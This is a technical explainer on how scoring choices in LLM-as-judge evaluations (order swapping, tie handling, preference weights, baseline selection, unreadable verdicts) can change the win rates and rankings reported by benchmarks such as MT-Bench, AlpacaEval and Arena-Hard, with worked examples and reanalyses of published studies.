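# Researcher degrees of freedom in LLM-as-judge evaluation protocols

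## How a judge model's verdicts become a reported result

A language-model judge is a language model that compares, rates or classifies the answers of other systems. Researchers use one when no program could check the answer, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii or an explanation of inflation for a five-year-old. People can grade such answers too, but human grading is slow and expensive. Researchers make about a dozen decisions in turning the answers into a published number. Most of these decisions have several defensible options, which do not all produce the same number.

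### Comparing, rating and classifying

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from June 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first systematic study of the practice. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a mark. Either format can include a reference solution. In mathematics, adding one reduced the trials in which GPT-4 accepted wrong answers from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20. MT-Bench, the paper's benchmark, uses single-answer grading. GPT-4 gives a mark out of ten to each of a system's replies to 80 two-turn questions, and the system's score is the mean of the 160 marks.

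Grading answers individually scales well because a new system adds only its own answers to grade. Zheng and colleagues warned, though, that this method may miss small differences, and that its scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems if every system is compared with every other.

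AlpacaEval, also from 2023, avoids this by comparing each candidate (the system under evaluation) with one fixed baseline. It began as a development metric for Alpaca, a Stanford instruction-following model, and uses 805 instructions typical of what visitors typed into Alpaca's web demo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that GPT-4 Turbo later became both the baseline and the basis of the judge. The judge outputs a probability that the candidate's answer is better, and the mean of these probabilities is the candidate's win rate. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, people found that systems could rank higher by writing longer answers, so Dubois and colleagues added a statistical correction for length.

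LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced the Arena-Hard benchmark in April 2024 in a post titled *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave the full account in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo score each one for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and kept 500. The judge compared each system's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-step preference scale. A run cost about $20 per system. The choice of judge affected how closely the results matched Chatbot Arena's human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus.

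In many evaluations, the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an answer is correct or a reply is harmful. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, studied one such task, in which judges classified 600 question-answer pairs for accuracy, and a separate rating task for sentiment and toxicity. Less commonly, judges rank several answers at once, a format included in the survey *From Generation to Judgment* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024).

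The early case for trusting LLM judges was that they agreed with people. On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict flipped when the two answers were swapped. Counting those flips as ties and including all ties lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Part of the drop is mechanical, because adding a third outcome reduces chance agreement from 50% to 33%. Either way, GPT-4 agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with one another, but the number people quote from the study depends heavily on how ties are handled.

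### One evaluation from start to finish

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) is a convenient example because it publishes every step of an Arena-Hard experiment. The experiment uses 500 prompts from Arena-Hard's second version, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. The candidate, GPT-4.1 mini, and the baseline, o3-mini, are both OpenAI models, and each has one stored answer per prompt. The judge is GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its output.

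For each prompt, the judge receives the user's request and two answers labelled A and B. Arena-Hard's standard instructions tell it to write its own answer first, compare both answers with that one and correct any mistakes. It is then to weigh helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where it matters, creativity, and to look for missing information. It must finish with one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, B significantly better. A script takes the last label in the output as the verdict, since a judge may discuss several before settling on one. When the script finds no label, Yorke drops the prompt from the comparison. Only 4 of 17,000 calls in the main experiment, run in October 2026, returned no usable verdict.

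Then the judge sees the same pair again in the opposite order, to account for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showing each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. They noted that the test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

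Newer judges generally show less position bias, but the amount varies widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far position A's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge, so rerunning it unchanged would not have exposed the bias.

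Order swapping produces two verdicts per prompt, which the researcher must combine. Zheng and colleagues record a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and a tie if the verdicts conflict. Yorke converts the labels to numbers from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring the candidate, and averages them. AlpacaEval instead runs the judge once per prompt, with the answers in random order, and relies on position bias cancelling out over many prompts. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly favours the candidate in the other, Zheng and colleagues' rule gives a tie, while Yorke's gives +0.5, which counts as a candidate win because it is above zero.

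The score is the average over all prompts, rescaled so that 50 means parity. Yorke's first October run gave 52.8. Arena-Hard's own method gives strong preferences extra weight, adjusts for length and formatting, and fits a Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into one strength score per system. Yorke applied that method to an earlier run, from May, together with Arena-Hard's published judgments of 27 other models, and got 48.0%, close to the 48.6% on the official leaderboard. The two results come from different runs as well as different scoring methods, so the comparison is loose. Still, a paper could cite the 52.8, but not the 48.0, to claim that GPT-4.1 mini beats o3-mini.

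The judge setup consists of the judge model and its prompt, output format and sampling settings. The protocol includes the judge setup, the baseline and the scoring rules. The table lists the decisions in order and what changing each one requires.

| Step | What the researcher decides | New judge calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Source, number, mix of topics | Yes, and new answers; dropping prompts only rescores |
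| Answers | The candidate's instructions and sampling settings | Yes, and new answers |
| Baseline | Which system every candidate faces | Yes, unless verdicts against it are already on file |
| Judge model | Model, version, temperature, output limit | Yes |
| Judge prompt | Criteria, reference answer, task description, reasoning before the verdict | Yes |
| Verdict format | Pairwise, rating or pass-or-fail; number of labels; ties or no ties | Yes; merging labels afterwards only rescores |
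| Answer order | One order at random, or both | Yes to add an order, no to drop one |
| Unreadable outputs | Retry, drop, or count as a tie | Only for a retry |
| Combining two orders | Average them, or call every conflict a tie | No |
| Ties and strong preferences | Half credit, exclusion, extra weight | No |
| Adjustments | Correction for length or formatting | No |
| Aggregation | Mean rating, win rate, Bradley-Terry score | No |
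| Claim | Which gap counts as a win, which comparisons to report | No |

The last column matters because some changes take more time and money to try than others. A new judge prompt on this benchmark requires another thousand calls. A new rule for ties only requires rerunning a script, so a researcher can try twenty of them in a morning. AlpacaEval's length correction also requires no new calls, because it is a regression on verdicts that the judge has already given.

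### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the open decisions in collecting and analysing data "researcher degrees of freedom" and simulated how these decisions affect a significance test. At the usual threshold, a test should give a false positive only 5% of the time when no effect exists. They generated 15,000 random samples with no effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses was significant.

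The option to report either of two outcome measures, or their average, raised the false-positive rate to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%. The option to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four would find a significant effect in 60.7% of samples, because each extra analysis is another chance at a false positive and only one has to succeed.

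They made the same point with real students. After adjusting for fathers' ages, they found that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by birth date, than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040).

These freedoms have rough counterparts in a judge evaluation. Choosing between outcome measures resembles choosing between scores, adding a control variable resembles applying a length correction, and dropping a condition resembles dropping a baseline. The effects of small choices compound in both settings. The 61% figure does not carry over, because it is specific to small samples, a true effect of exactly zero and a 5% significance threshold, and a leaderboard score has no such threshold.

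Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem to real ambiguity about the right choice combined with a wish for a positive result, rather than to cheating. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem can arise even when a researcher performs only one analysis. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the rules about coding, exclusion and comparison. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the stated error rate holds. They believed that researchers usually perform T(y; φ(y)) instead, a single test whose rules would have been different had the data been different. They saw no reason to think that researchers commonly run many tests and report the best.

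The same thing can happen in a judge evaluation. Suppose a team finds that 40% of its verdicts are ties and reasonably decides to drop them because they carry no information. With 10% ties, it would have kept them. The team computed only one score and hid nothing, but its scoring rule still depended on its results. Preregistration, which means publishing the rules before seeing the data, would prevent this. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths do little harm where real differences are large and measurement error is small. For example, a candidate that wins on 95% of prompts will come out ahead under any reasonable treatment of ties.

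### What varies, and what moves as a result

Two evaluations of the same candidate can disagree because of rerun noise as well as choice of protocol. Hosted models are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Yorke's three runs of the default setup, all on the same day, scored 52.8, 54.2 and 53.5.

The finite sample of prompts adds further uncertainty, since a different 500 prompts of the same kind would have given a different score. The usual way to estimate this is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies. Arena-Hard's method gives a 90% interval of 46.3% to 50.3% around the May score of 48.0%. Such an interval also includes much of the rerun noise, because that noise already affects the stored verdicts.

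No such interval accounts for the choice of protocol. When Yorke told the judge to return only its label, without reasoning, and removed several other instructions, the score fell by 4.1 points. More prompts would narrow the bootstrap interval and average out most of the rerun noise, but they would give a more precise estimate of the 4.1-point drop without removing it.

How much this variation matters depends on whether the reader wants the aggregate score or the outcomes on individual prompts. Rerunning the default setup unchanged moved the aggregate score by about one point, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (candidate win, tie or baseline win). Between the first and second runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the aggregate score.

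Averaging does not correct individual verdicts. One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both submissions against them. The candidate's program failed all three and the baseline's passed them all. In May the default setup recorded a decisive win for the candidate, but a rerun of the same setup in August reversed the verdict. An error like this has little effect on a leaderboard average, but it matters to someone who trains a model on individual verdicts or uses them to flag unsafe replies.

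The conclusion a reader takes away does not track the score or the verdicts in any simple way. The label-only instructions lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 53.5 to 49.4, which changed the nominal winner because the score crossed 50. A candidate at 80 could lose the same four points without changing the conclusion. Rank is even more sensitive, because several neighbouring models score within about two points of one another. Scored by Arena-Hard's method, the three unchanged October runs put GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. "Roughly level with o3-mini" is a fair summary of all three runs, but "a top-ten model" is true of only one. Yorke chose this pair because its published result was close to 50%, which makes crossings easy to see. A less even match should produce fewer crossings.

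## What the scoring rules do to a fixed set of verdicts

Several of the decisions listed above need no new judge calls, so their effect can be calculated from existing verdicts. In a hypothetical evaluation of 100 prompts, the judge sees every pair of responses in both orders and each time names the candidate, the baseline or a tie.

| Verdicts on the prompt | Prompts | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|
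| Candidate wins in both orders | 36 | None |
| Baseline wins in both orders | 30 | None |
| Tie in both orders | 8 | None |
| Reversal (a different winner in each order) | 16 | 12 favour the first answer shown, 4 the second |
| Candidate wins once, tie once | 6 | 4 of the wins come with the candidate first |
| Baseline wins once, tie once | 4 | 3 of the wins come with the baseline first |

This judge leans towards the first answer it sees, as the reversals show.

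### Combining the two orders

The rule that needs the fewest judge calls is to show each pair in only one order. With the candidate always first, it wins 52 prompts, ties 13 and loses 35. Its half-credit win rate (wins plus half the ties, divided by all comparisons) is 58.5%. With the candidate always second, it wins 42, ties 13 and loses 45, for a rate of 48.5%. Position bias shifts the win rate by ten points here, so the choice of order determines which model wins.

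If a coin toss decides the order for each prompt, the expected score is halfway between the two, 53.5%. The standard deviation across sets of tosses is 2.2 points, and about 4% of sets put the candidate below 50%. Zheng and colleagues call random ordering the more aggressive option and recommend it only at large scale, which fits the arithmetic, since the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points with 805 prompts and the same mix of verdicts. For comparison, AlpacaEval's documentation gives a standard error of 1.7 points for a system with a 41% win rate.

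Three other rules use both orders:

- Under the agreement rule, an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and everything else is a tie. The candidate has 36 wins, 34 ties and 30 losses, which gives 53%.
- Under the sign rule, a candidate win counts +1, a tie 0 and a baseline win −1. The researcher averages the two orders and keeps only the sign, so a win and a tie make a win. The candidate has 42 wins, 24 ties and 34 losses, which gives 54%.
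- Under pooling, all 200 verdicts count separately. The candidate has 94 wins, 26 ties and 80 losses, which gives 53.5%.

These scores are close because a reversal is worth half a win under every one of the rules. The rules disagree only about the ten prompts that combine a win with a tie. A candidate win and a tie are together worth 0.5 under the agreement rule, 0.75 under pooling and 1 under the sign rule. For a baseline win and a tie, the values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Write m₊ for the percentage of prompts with a candidate win and a tie, and m₋ for the percentage with a baseline win and a tie. Then

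agreement score = pooled score − (m₊ − m₋)/4

sign score = pooled score + (m₊ − m₋)/4

In the example, m₊ is 6 and m₋ is 4, so each rule gives a score half a point from the pooled score. If all ten prompts had favoured the candidate, the agreement and sign rules would have differed by only five points.

The sign rule has a drawback on single prompts, because it records a win even when the evidence is weak. Yorke found three Arena-Hard prompts on which both systems' answers passed every available check. On two of them, every win under the sign rule came from an average of plus or minus 0.5.

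With five labels, coded from −2 to 2, the result above no longer holds because reversals don't have to cancel. Suppose the judge strongly prefers the candidate in one order (+2) and slightly prefers the baseline in the other (−1). The average is +0.5, so the sign rule records a candidate win even though the judge picked a different winner each time. The agreement rule records a tie. A researcher can avoid this by treating averages of ±0.5 as ties. When Yorke did so, the share of prompts that changed outcome on an unchanged rerun fell from 21.2% to 19.3%, so these narrow wins explain only a little of that instability.

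Swapping orders stops position bias from favouring either system, but a strong bias still pulls every system's score towards 50%, which makes good and mediocre candidates look more alike. For example, if a candidate should win on 70 prompts and lose on 30, but position bias turns half of each group into reversals, it ends up with 35 wins, 15 losses and 50 reversals. Its score is then 60% under any of the three rules, rather than 70%.

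### Ties

Half credit is one way to treat ties. Some researchers drop them and divide wins by wins plus losses, and others keep them in the denominator but give them no credit. The table applies each treatment to the same 200 verdicts.

| Rule for the two orders | Wins, ties, losses | Half credit | Ties dropped | Ties as non-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate first only | 52, 13, 35 | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52% |
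| Candidate second only | 42, 13, 45 | 48.5% | 48.3% | 42% |
| Agreement | 36, 34, 30 | 53% | 54.5% | 36% |
| Sign | 42, 24, 34 | 54% | 55.3% | 42% |
| Pooling | 94, 26, 80 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 47% |

If ties earn half credit or are dropped, the scores from the three rules that use both orders differ by about a point at most. If ties count as non-wins, their scores spread over 11 points because the rules produce different numbers of ties. The rule that gives the candidate 36% gives the baseline only 30%, so the candidate won more prompts than it lost, though its score is easy to misread as a heavy defeat.

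Dubois and colleagues want a win rate to have two properties. Exchanging candidate and baseline should turn a score of x into 100 − x, and a system compared with itself should score 50%. Half credit for ties satisfies both. Dropping ties satisfies the first, but gives no score when every comparison is a tie, because it divides zero by zero. Counting ties as non-wins satisfies neither, and a system compared with itself could score 0%. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always returned a tie for two identical answers. AlpacaEval's scoring avoids this problem by giving each side half a preference whenever the two outputs are the same.

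The non-win rule is nevertheless in current use. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares AI research agents by the share of task-and-rival pairs in which an agent's score is strictly higher. The scores are test metrics, not judge verdicts, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper rounds them to three decimals before comparing, because the published baselines are given to only three. The number of ties depends on this rounding, and a tie counts as a win for neither agent.

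The choice of tie rule can also change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose system A has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties against the baseline, and system B has 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties.

| | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 60% | 55% | A |
| Ties dropped | 75% | 56.3% | A |
| Ties as non-wins | 30% | 45% | B |

Both rankings are reasonable. System A rarely does worse than the baseline, which matters to a company replacing a product that already works. System B more often gives an answer the judge prefers outright, which may matter more to someone looking for visible improvements. A reported "win rate" is ambiguous if the paper doesn't specify which of the two it measured.

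Half credit and dropping ties can also produce different rankings. A system C with 15 wins, 7 losses and 78 ties scores 54% with half credit, just behind B. With ties dropped, it scores 68.2% and is far ahead. The higher score uses only 22 prompts, so its standard error is about 10 points, compared with 2.3 points for the half-credit score. Dropping ties inflates small leads, and readers can't see how little evidence supports them unless the researcher also reports how many comparisons remain.

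Dropping ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues measured how often three judges agreed with human voters on about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena. With order conflicts and all ties by judge or voter left out, GPT-4 agreed 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, so the judges look similar. With conflicts counted as ties and all ties included, the figures are 64%, 53% and 54%. GPT-4's advantage was mostly that it gave a usable answer more often. Leaving out ties and conflicts kept 1,944 comparisons for GPT-4, 1,475 for Claude and 1,567 for GPT-3.5, and removed many of the weaker judges' order conflicts.

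### Strength of preference

According to Yorke, Arena-Hard counts a significant preference as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win. LMSYS argued that large losses should be penalized more than small ones, and reported that the extra weight helped to separate models.

Giving strong verdicts triple weight can change the winner. Suppose a candidate has 30 strong wins, 10 slight wins, 10 ties, 45 slight losses and 5 strong losses. Without weights, it has 40 wins and 50 losses, and it scores 45% when ties count as half a win. With the triple weight, its wins count for 3 × 30 + 10 = 100 and its losses for 3 × 5 + 45 = 60. Each side gets 5 for the ties, so the candidate's score becomes 105/170, or about 62%.

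For a general weight w on strong preferences, the score is (30w + 15)/(35w + 65), which exceeds 50% when w is above 1.4. The candidate therefore wins above that weight, but loses if a strong preference counts no more than a slight one. The verdicts don't determine which weight is correct. Some extra weight is reasonable, since a program that fails is worse than one with untidy comments, but using three is a convention.

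Yorke instead treats the five labels as equally spaced, so a strong win is worth 100, a slight win 75, a tie 50, a slight loss 25 and a strong loss 0. The candidate above then scores 53.75%. Yorke acknowledges that equal spacing is also a convention. In that study's main comparisons, both methods led to the same conclusions.

A candidate that wins slightly on every prompt scores 75% with equal spacing and 100% with Arena-Hard's weights. This difference probably explains much of the gap between two published scores for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which are 82.6% on LMSYS's original Arena-Hard leaderboard and 0.685 on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset page. The Stanford scale runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, as it would if each score averaged two equally spaced five-label verdicts. The two sets of verdicts may differ in other ways, so scoring may not explain the whole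 14-point gap.

Weights also make the score depend on how readily a judge uses its strongest label. Suppose a second judge picks the same winner on every prompt but calls 20 of the candidate's 30 strong wins slight. The unweighted score is still 45%, but the triple-weighted score falls from 62% to exactly 50%. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus was much less likely than GPT-4 Turbo to call an answer significantly better, even when it had identified an error in the other answer. The two judges' verdicts were within one step of each other 80% of the time, but Arena-Hard's weights triple a verdict's value when it moves one step from slight to strong.

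AlpacaEval's change of scoring rule can also shift the win rate. The first version counted how often the judge ranked the candidate's answer above the baseline's, while version 2.0 averages the judge's probabilities that the candidate's answer is better. Suppose the judge gives the candidate a 55% chance of being better on 60 of 100 prompts and a 10% chance on the other 40. Counting the more likely verdict gives the candidate a 60% win rate, but averaging the probabilities gives 37%, because its wins are much narrower than its losses.

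There is some evidence that the probabilities carry useful information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judge models on ratings and direct comparisons, using pairs of answers with a known human preference. The average of the judge's distribution beat its single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that the most likely verdict often produces ties. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9, its most likely mark was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, compared with 35% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Within those ties, the average mark was higher for the answer people preferred about 70% of the time.

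The gain depends on the judge and the task. When GPT-4o chose between two answers without reasoning first, accuracy rose only from 89.7% to 90.5% on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 58.9% to 68.6%. Reasoning before the verdict also tends to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so averaging them adds little. Even when a judge's probabilities are informative, a reader who wants to know how often the candidate is better may still prefer a count, because accuracy on individual pairs does not determine what a headline score should measure.

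A researcher who uses probabilities must again decide how to combine the two orders, and can average before or after choosing a verdict. Suppose the judge gives the candidate a 90% chance of winning in one order and 40% in the other. Choosing a verdict for each order first gives each side one win, so the result is a tie. Averaging first gives the candidate 65%, so the candidate wins. Wang and colleagues point out that choosing first discards information about how sure the judge was each time.

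### Unreadable verdicts

When an output contains no readable label, the researcher can retry, drop the prompt, call it a tie or count it as a loss for the candidate. The agreement rule produces 36 wins, 34 ties and 30 losses. If three of those wins were unreadable, dropping the prompts or calling them ties would give 51.5%, while counting them as losses would give exactly 50%.

Dropping and tying agree here because dropping a prompt amounts to assuming that it would have scored the average of the others, which for a candidate near 50% is almost the same as a tie. For a candidate at 80% with 3% of prompts missing, treating those prompts as ties lowers its score by about 0.9 points.

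Failures are usually rare, but their rate varies between judges. In Zheng and colleagues' position-bias test with their standard prompt, GPT-4 made no format errors, Claude-v1 made them on 1.2% of pairs and GPT-3.5 on 2.5%. Yorke's GPT-4.1 runs lost almost no prompts, whereas an earlier run with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge lost 15 of 500. If the remaining 485 prompts give a score of 53%, the score for all 500 must be between 51.4% and 54.4%, whatever the missing verdicts would have been.

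That range is narrow but wide enough to matter in a close contest. The missing prompts also may not be typical, because eight of Gemini's 18 unreadable outputs hit the length limit, which could happen more often on prompts that are hard to judge. Yorke checked for this and found the lost prompts spread across both subjects and all three outcomes, with no difference in answer length or formatting.

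With order swapping, a prompt can lose one of its two verdicts. Keeping the other would bring back position bias for that prompt, so Yorke drops the whole prompt. Yorke also compares two judges only on prompts that both completed, because otherwise a difference between the judges could come from the prompts that one of them failed to grade.

### What MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do

The three best-known judge benchmarks use different rules at nearly every step.

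| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Mean mark out of ten | Mean probability of beating the baseline, adjusted for length | Estimated win rate against the baseline |
| Orders | One answer at a time; agreement rule in pairwise studies | One order per prompt, at random | Both orders, all verdicts pooled |
| Ties | Do not arise in the headline score; pairwise results appear with and without them | Half a preference each for identical outputs | Half a win each |
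| Strength of preference | Size of the mark | The judge's probability | Strong preference counts as three wins |

MT-Bench's headline score avoids most of these rules because the judge marks each answer separately instead of comparing two. The rules apply again once someone converts the marks into wins and losses, as Zheng and colleagues did to compare the two methods. Two equal marks then count as a tie, and marking produced more ties than direct comparison did.

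Arena-Hard converts its weighted verdicts into a score with a Bradley-Terry model, which changes little in its basic version. The model gives the candidate a strength β_c and the baseline a strength β_b, and sets the candidate's chance of beating the baseline at 1/(1 + e^−(β_c − β_b)). Since every comparison has the baseline on one side, the best-fitting strength for a candidate depends only on its own verdicts. That strength reproduces the candidate's weighted share of wins, so the 62% in the example above would stay 62%. The model has a larger effect once researchers add corrections for length and formatting, because all the systems then share those corrections.

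AlpacaEval's leaderboard is now mainly a historical record. It was last updated in December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software company Klu. The toolkit has since added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, but scores from that judge are not comparable with the published ones.

### Which rules can change the winner

Of these scoring choices, the one among agreement, sign and pooling matters least if the judge sees both orders and uses three labels, and ties earn half credit. It can change the winner only if the pooled score is within (m₊ − m₋)/4 points of 50%, which in the worked example means between 49.5% and 50.5%.

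Giving ties half credit and dropping them always produce the same winner against the baseline, because both scores exceed 50% exactly when wins outnumber losses. The two rules can still rank two candidates differently, as they do for systems B and C. Counting ties as non-wins can also change the ranking, and a score below 50% then no longer means that the system lost to the baseline, so readers also need the number of losses. The choice of rule matters most when the number of ties depends on the judge's instructions. In Yorke's experiment, asking for the label alone raised the tie rate from 18.5% to 43.5%.

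Using verdicts from only one presentation order can change the winner when position bias is larger than the candidate's lead. Weighting verdicts by strength or probability can also change it when one system wins more often and the other wins by larger margins. In that case, collecting more prompts or using a perfect judge would not make the weighted and unweighted scores agree, because they measure different things.

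## Reanalysis of stored comparisons: baselines, ties, length adjustment and ranking methods

The worked examples above used invented verdicts. Several research groups have tested the same kinds of choice on real verdicts by reanalysing large sets of stored comparisons, changing only which comparisons they include or how they summarise them.

### The choice of baseline

Comparing each system with a single baseline takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair of systems. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair to find out what is lost by using a single baseline. Five open-weight judges compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version, of which 500 are technical and 250 are creative writing. Each judge produced 173,250 verdicts, for a total of 866,250. These totals imply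 only one verdict per pair and prompt, so order swapping did not offset position bias.

Because comparisons are stored for every pair of models, any of the 22 models can serve as the baseline. The researcher keeps only the 21 sets of comparisons that involve the baseline and ranks the models by win rate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared each of these rankings with a reference ranking from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all 231 pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings order D of the 231 pairs differently, tau is 1 − 2D/231.

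With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked Google model, with a tau of 0.957, and the worst was OpenAI's o3, with 0.818. The Gemma-based ranking therefore differed from the reference on 5 pairs, and the o3-based ranking on 21. The table also gives the agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The table's values come from the paper's full results for each baseline, which do not always match its summary table.

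| Judge | All pairs: best baseline | All pairs: o3 | Human votes: best baseline | Human votes: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst baseline in every column. Tau was highest with baselines of middling strength and lower with strong or weak ones, though the drop at the weak end was less consistent. With Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models, as the baseline, tau was only 0.827 when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge but 0.922 when GPT-OSS 120B was. This pattern complicates the common practice of using the strongest available model as a gold standard or a weak one as a floor.

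Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. Averaged over baselines, the tau with human votes ran from 0.343 for the worst judge to 0.510 for the best, a gap of 0.167. Changing the baseline moved tau by 0.162 to 0.295, depending on the judge. This comparison probably overstates the baseline's importance a little, because the range across 22 baselines will usually be wider than the range across five judges. Still, researchers tend to justify their choice of judge at much greater length than their choice of baseline, which they barely justify.

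The inverted U arises because a prompt helps to rank two candidates only if they get different results against the baseline. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't help to rank candidates when o3 is the baseline. If a share p of the candidates beats the baseline on some prompt, the chance that the prompt separates two randomly chosen candidates is about 2p(1 − p). That chance is 50% when half of the candidates win and 18% when a tenth of them do.

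The paper's measure of this is informativeness, the share of all combinations of a prompt and two candidates in which the candidates get different verdicts against the baseline. It was 45% for o3, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 61% for o3-mini, the baseline in Yorke's experiment. Informativeness accounted for 59% of the variance in tau across baselines. The o3 figure overstates how informative o3 is for a ranking by win rate, because it counts a slight loss and a significant loss as different verdicts, while a win rate treats them the same. The 500 prompts on which every candidate lost to o3 therefore do not affect such a ranking.

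Informativeness also determines how many prompts a benchmark needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test, which discards the prompts where two candidates get the same verdict and checks whether one does better on more than half of the rest. The table shows the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level (one-sided).

| Better candidate's share of differing prompts | Differing prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
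|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to reliably detect a 55–45 difference, whichever of the 22 baselines is used. At the average informativeness across all pairs, the sign test needs 1,143 prompts, and a test that also uses the size of each preference needs about 930. The real requirement may be higher, because two closely matched candidates probably get the same verdict more often than most pairs do.

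Adding prompts helps an average baseline more than a bad one. Averaged over all baselines, agreement with the human ranking matched that of the all-pairs ranking at about 600 prompts, but it remained far lower when o3 was the baseline. The problem also appears on AlpacaEval's instructions. With 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau ranged from 0.600 with Falcon 40B as the baseline to 0.964 with Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B. It was 0.782 with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that AlpacaEval's own baseline comes from.

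A researcher can screen for bad baselines with a small set of prompts. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated informativeness from ten prompts and at least eight models, the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the full results. With three systems or fewer, comparing all pairs takes no more judge calls than comparing each with an outside baseline. A paper that proposes an improvement to an existing method can use that method as its baseline, provided it draws no conclusions about how the other systems compare with each other. Whether a baseline is mediocre depends on the models being compared, so a benchmark for frontier models needs a baseline that is strong by any ordinary standard.

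### Preferences that do not add up

Ranking two systems by their results against a baseline assumes that those results show how the two would do against each other. Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Bradley-Terry model makes the stronger assumption that a single strength per system accounts for every pairwise win rate.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared all pairs of 20 models, twice in each order. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are equally strong, GPT-4 Turbo should also score 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore leads GPT-4o by four points when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but ties with it in a direct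 comparison. GPT-4 Turbo was judging its own answers, which may have helped it, but a constant bonus would only have raised its measured strength and would not have made the three results inconsistent.

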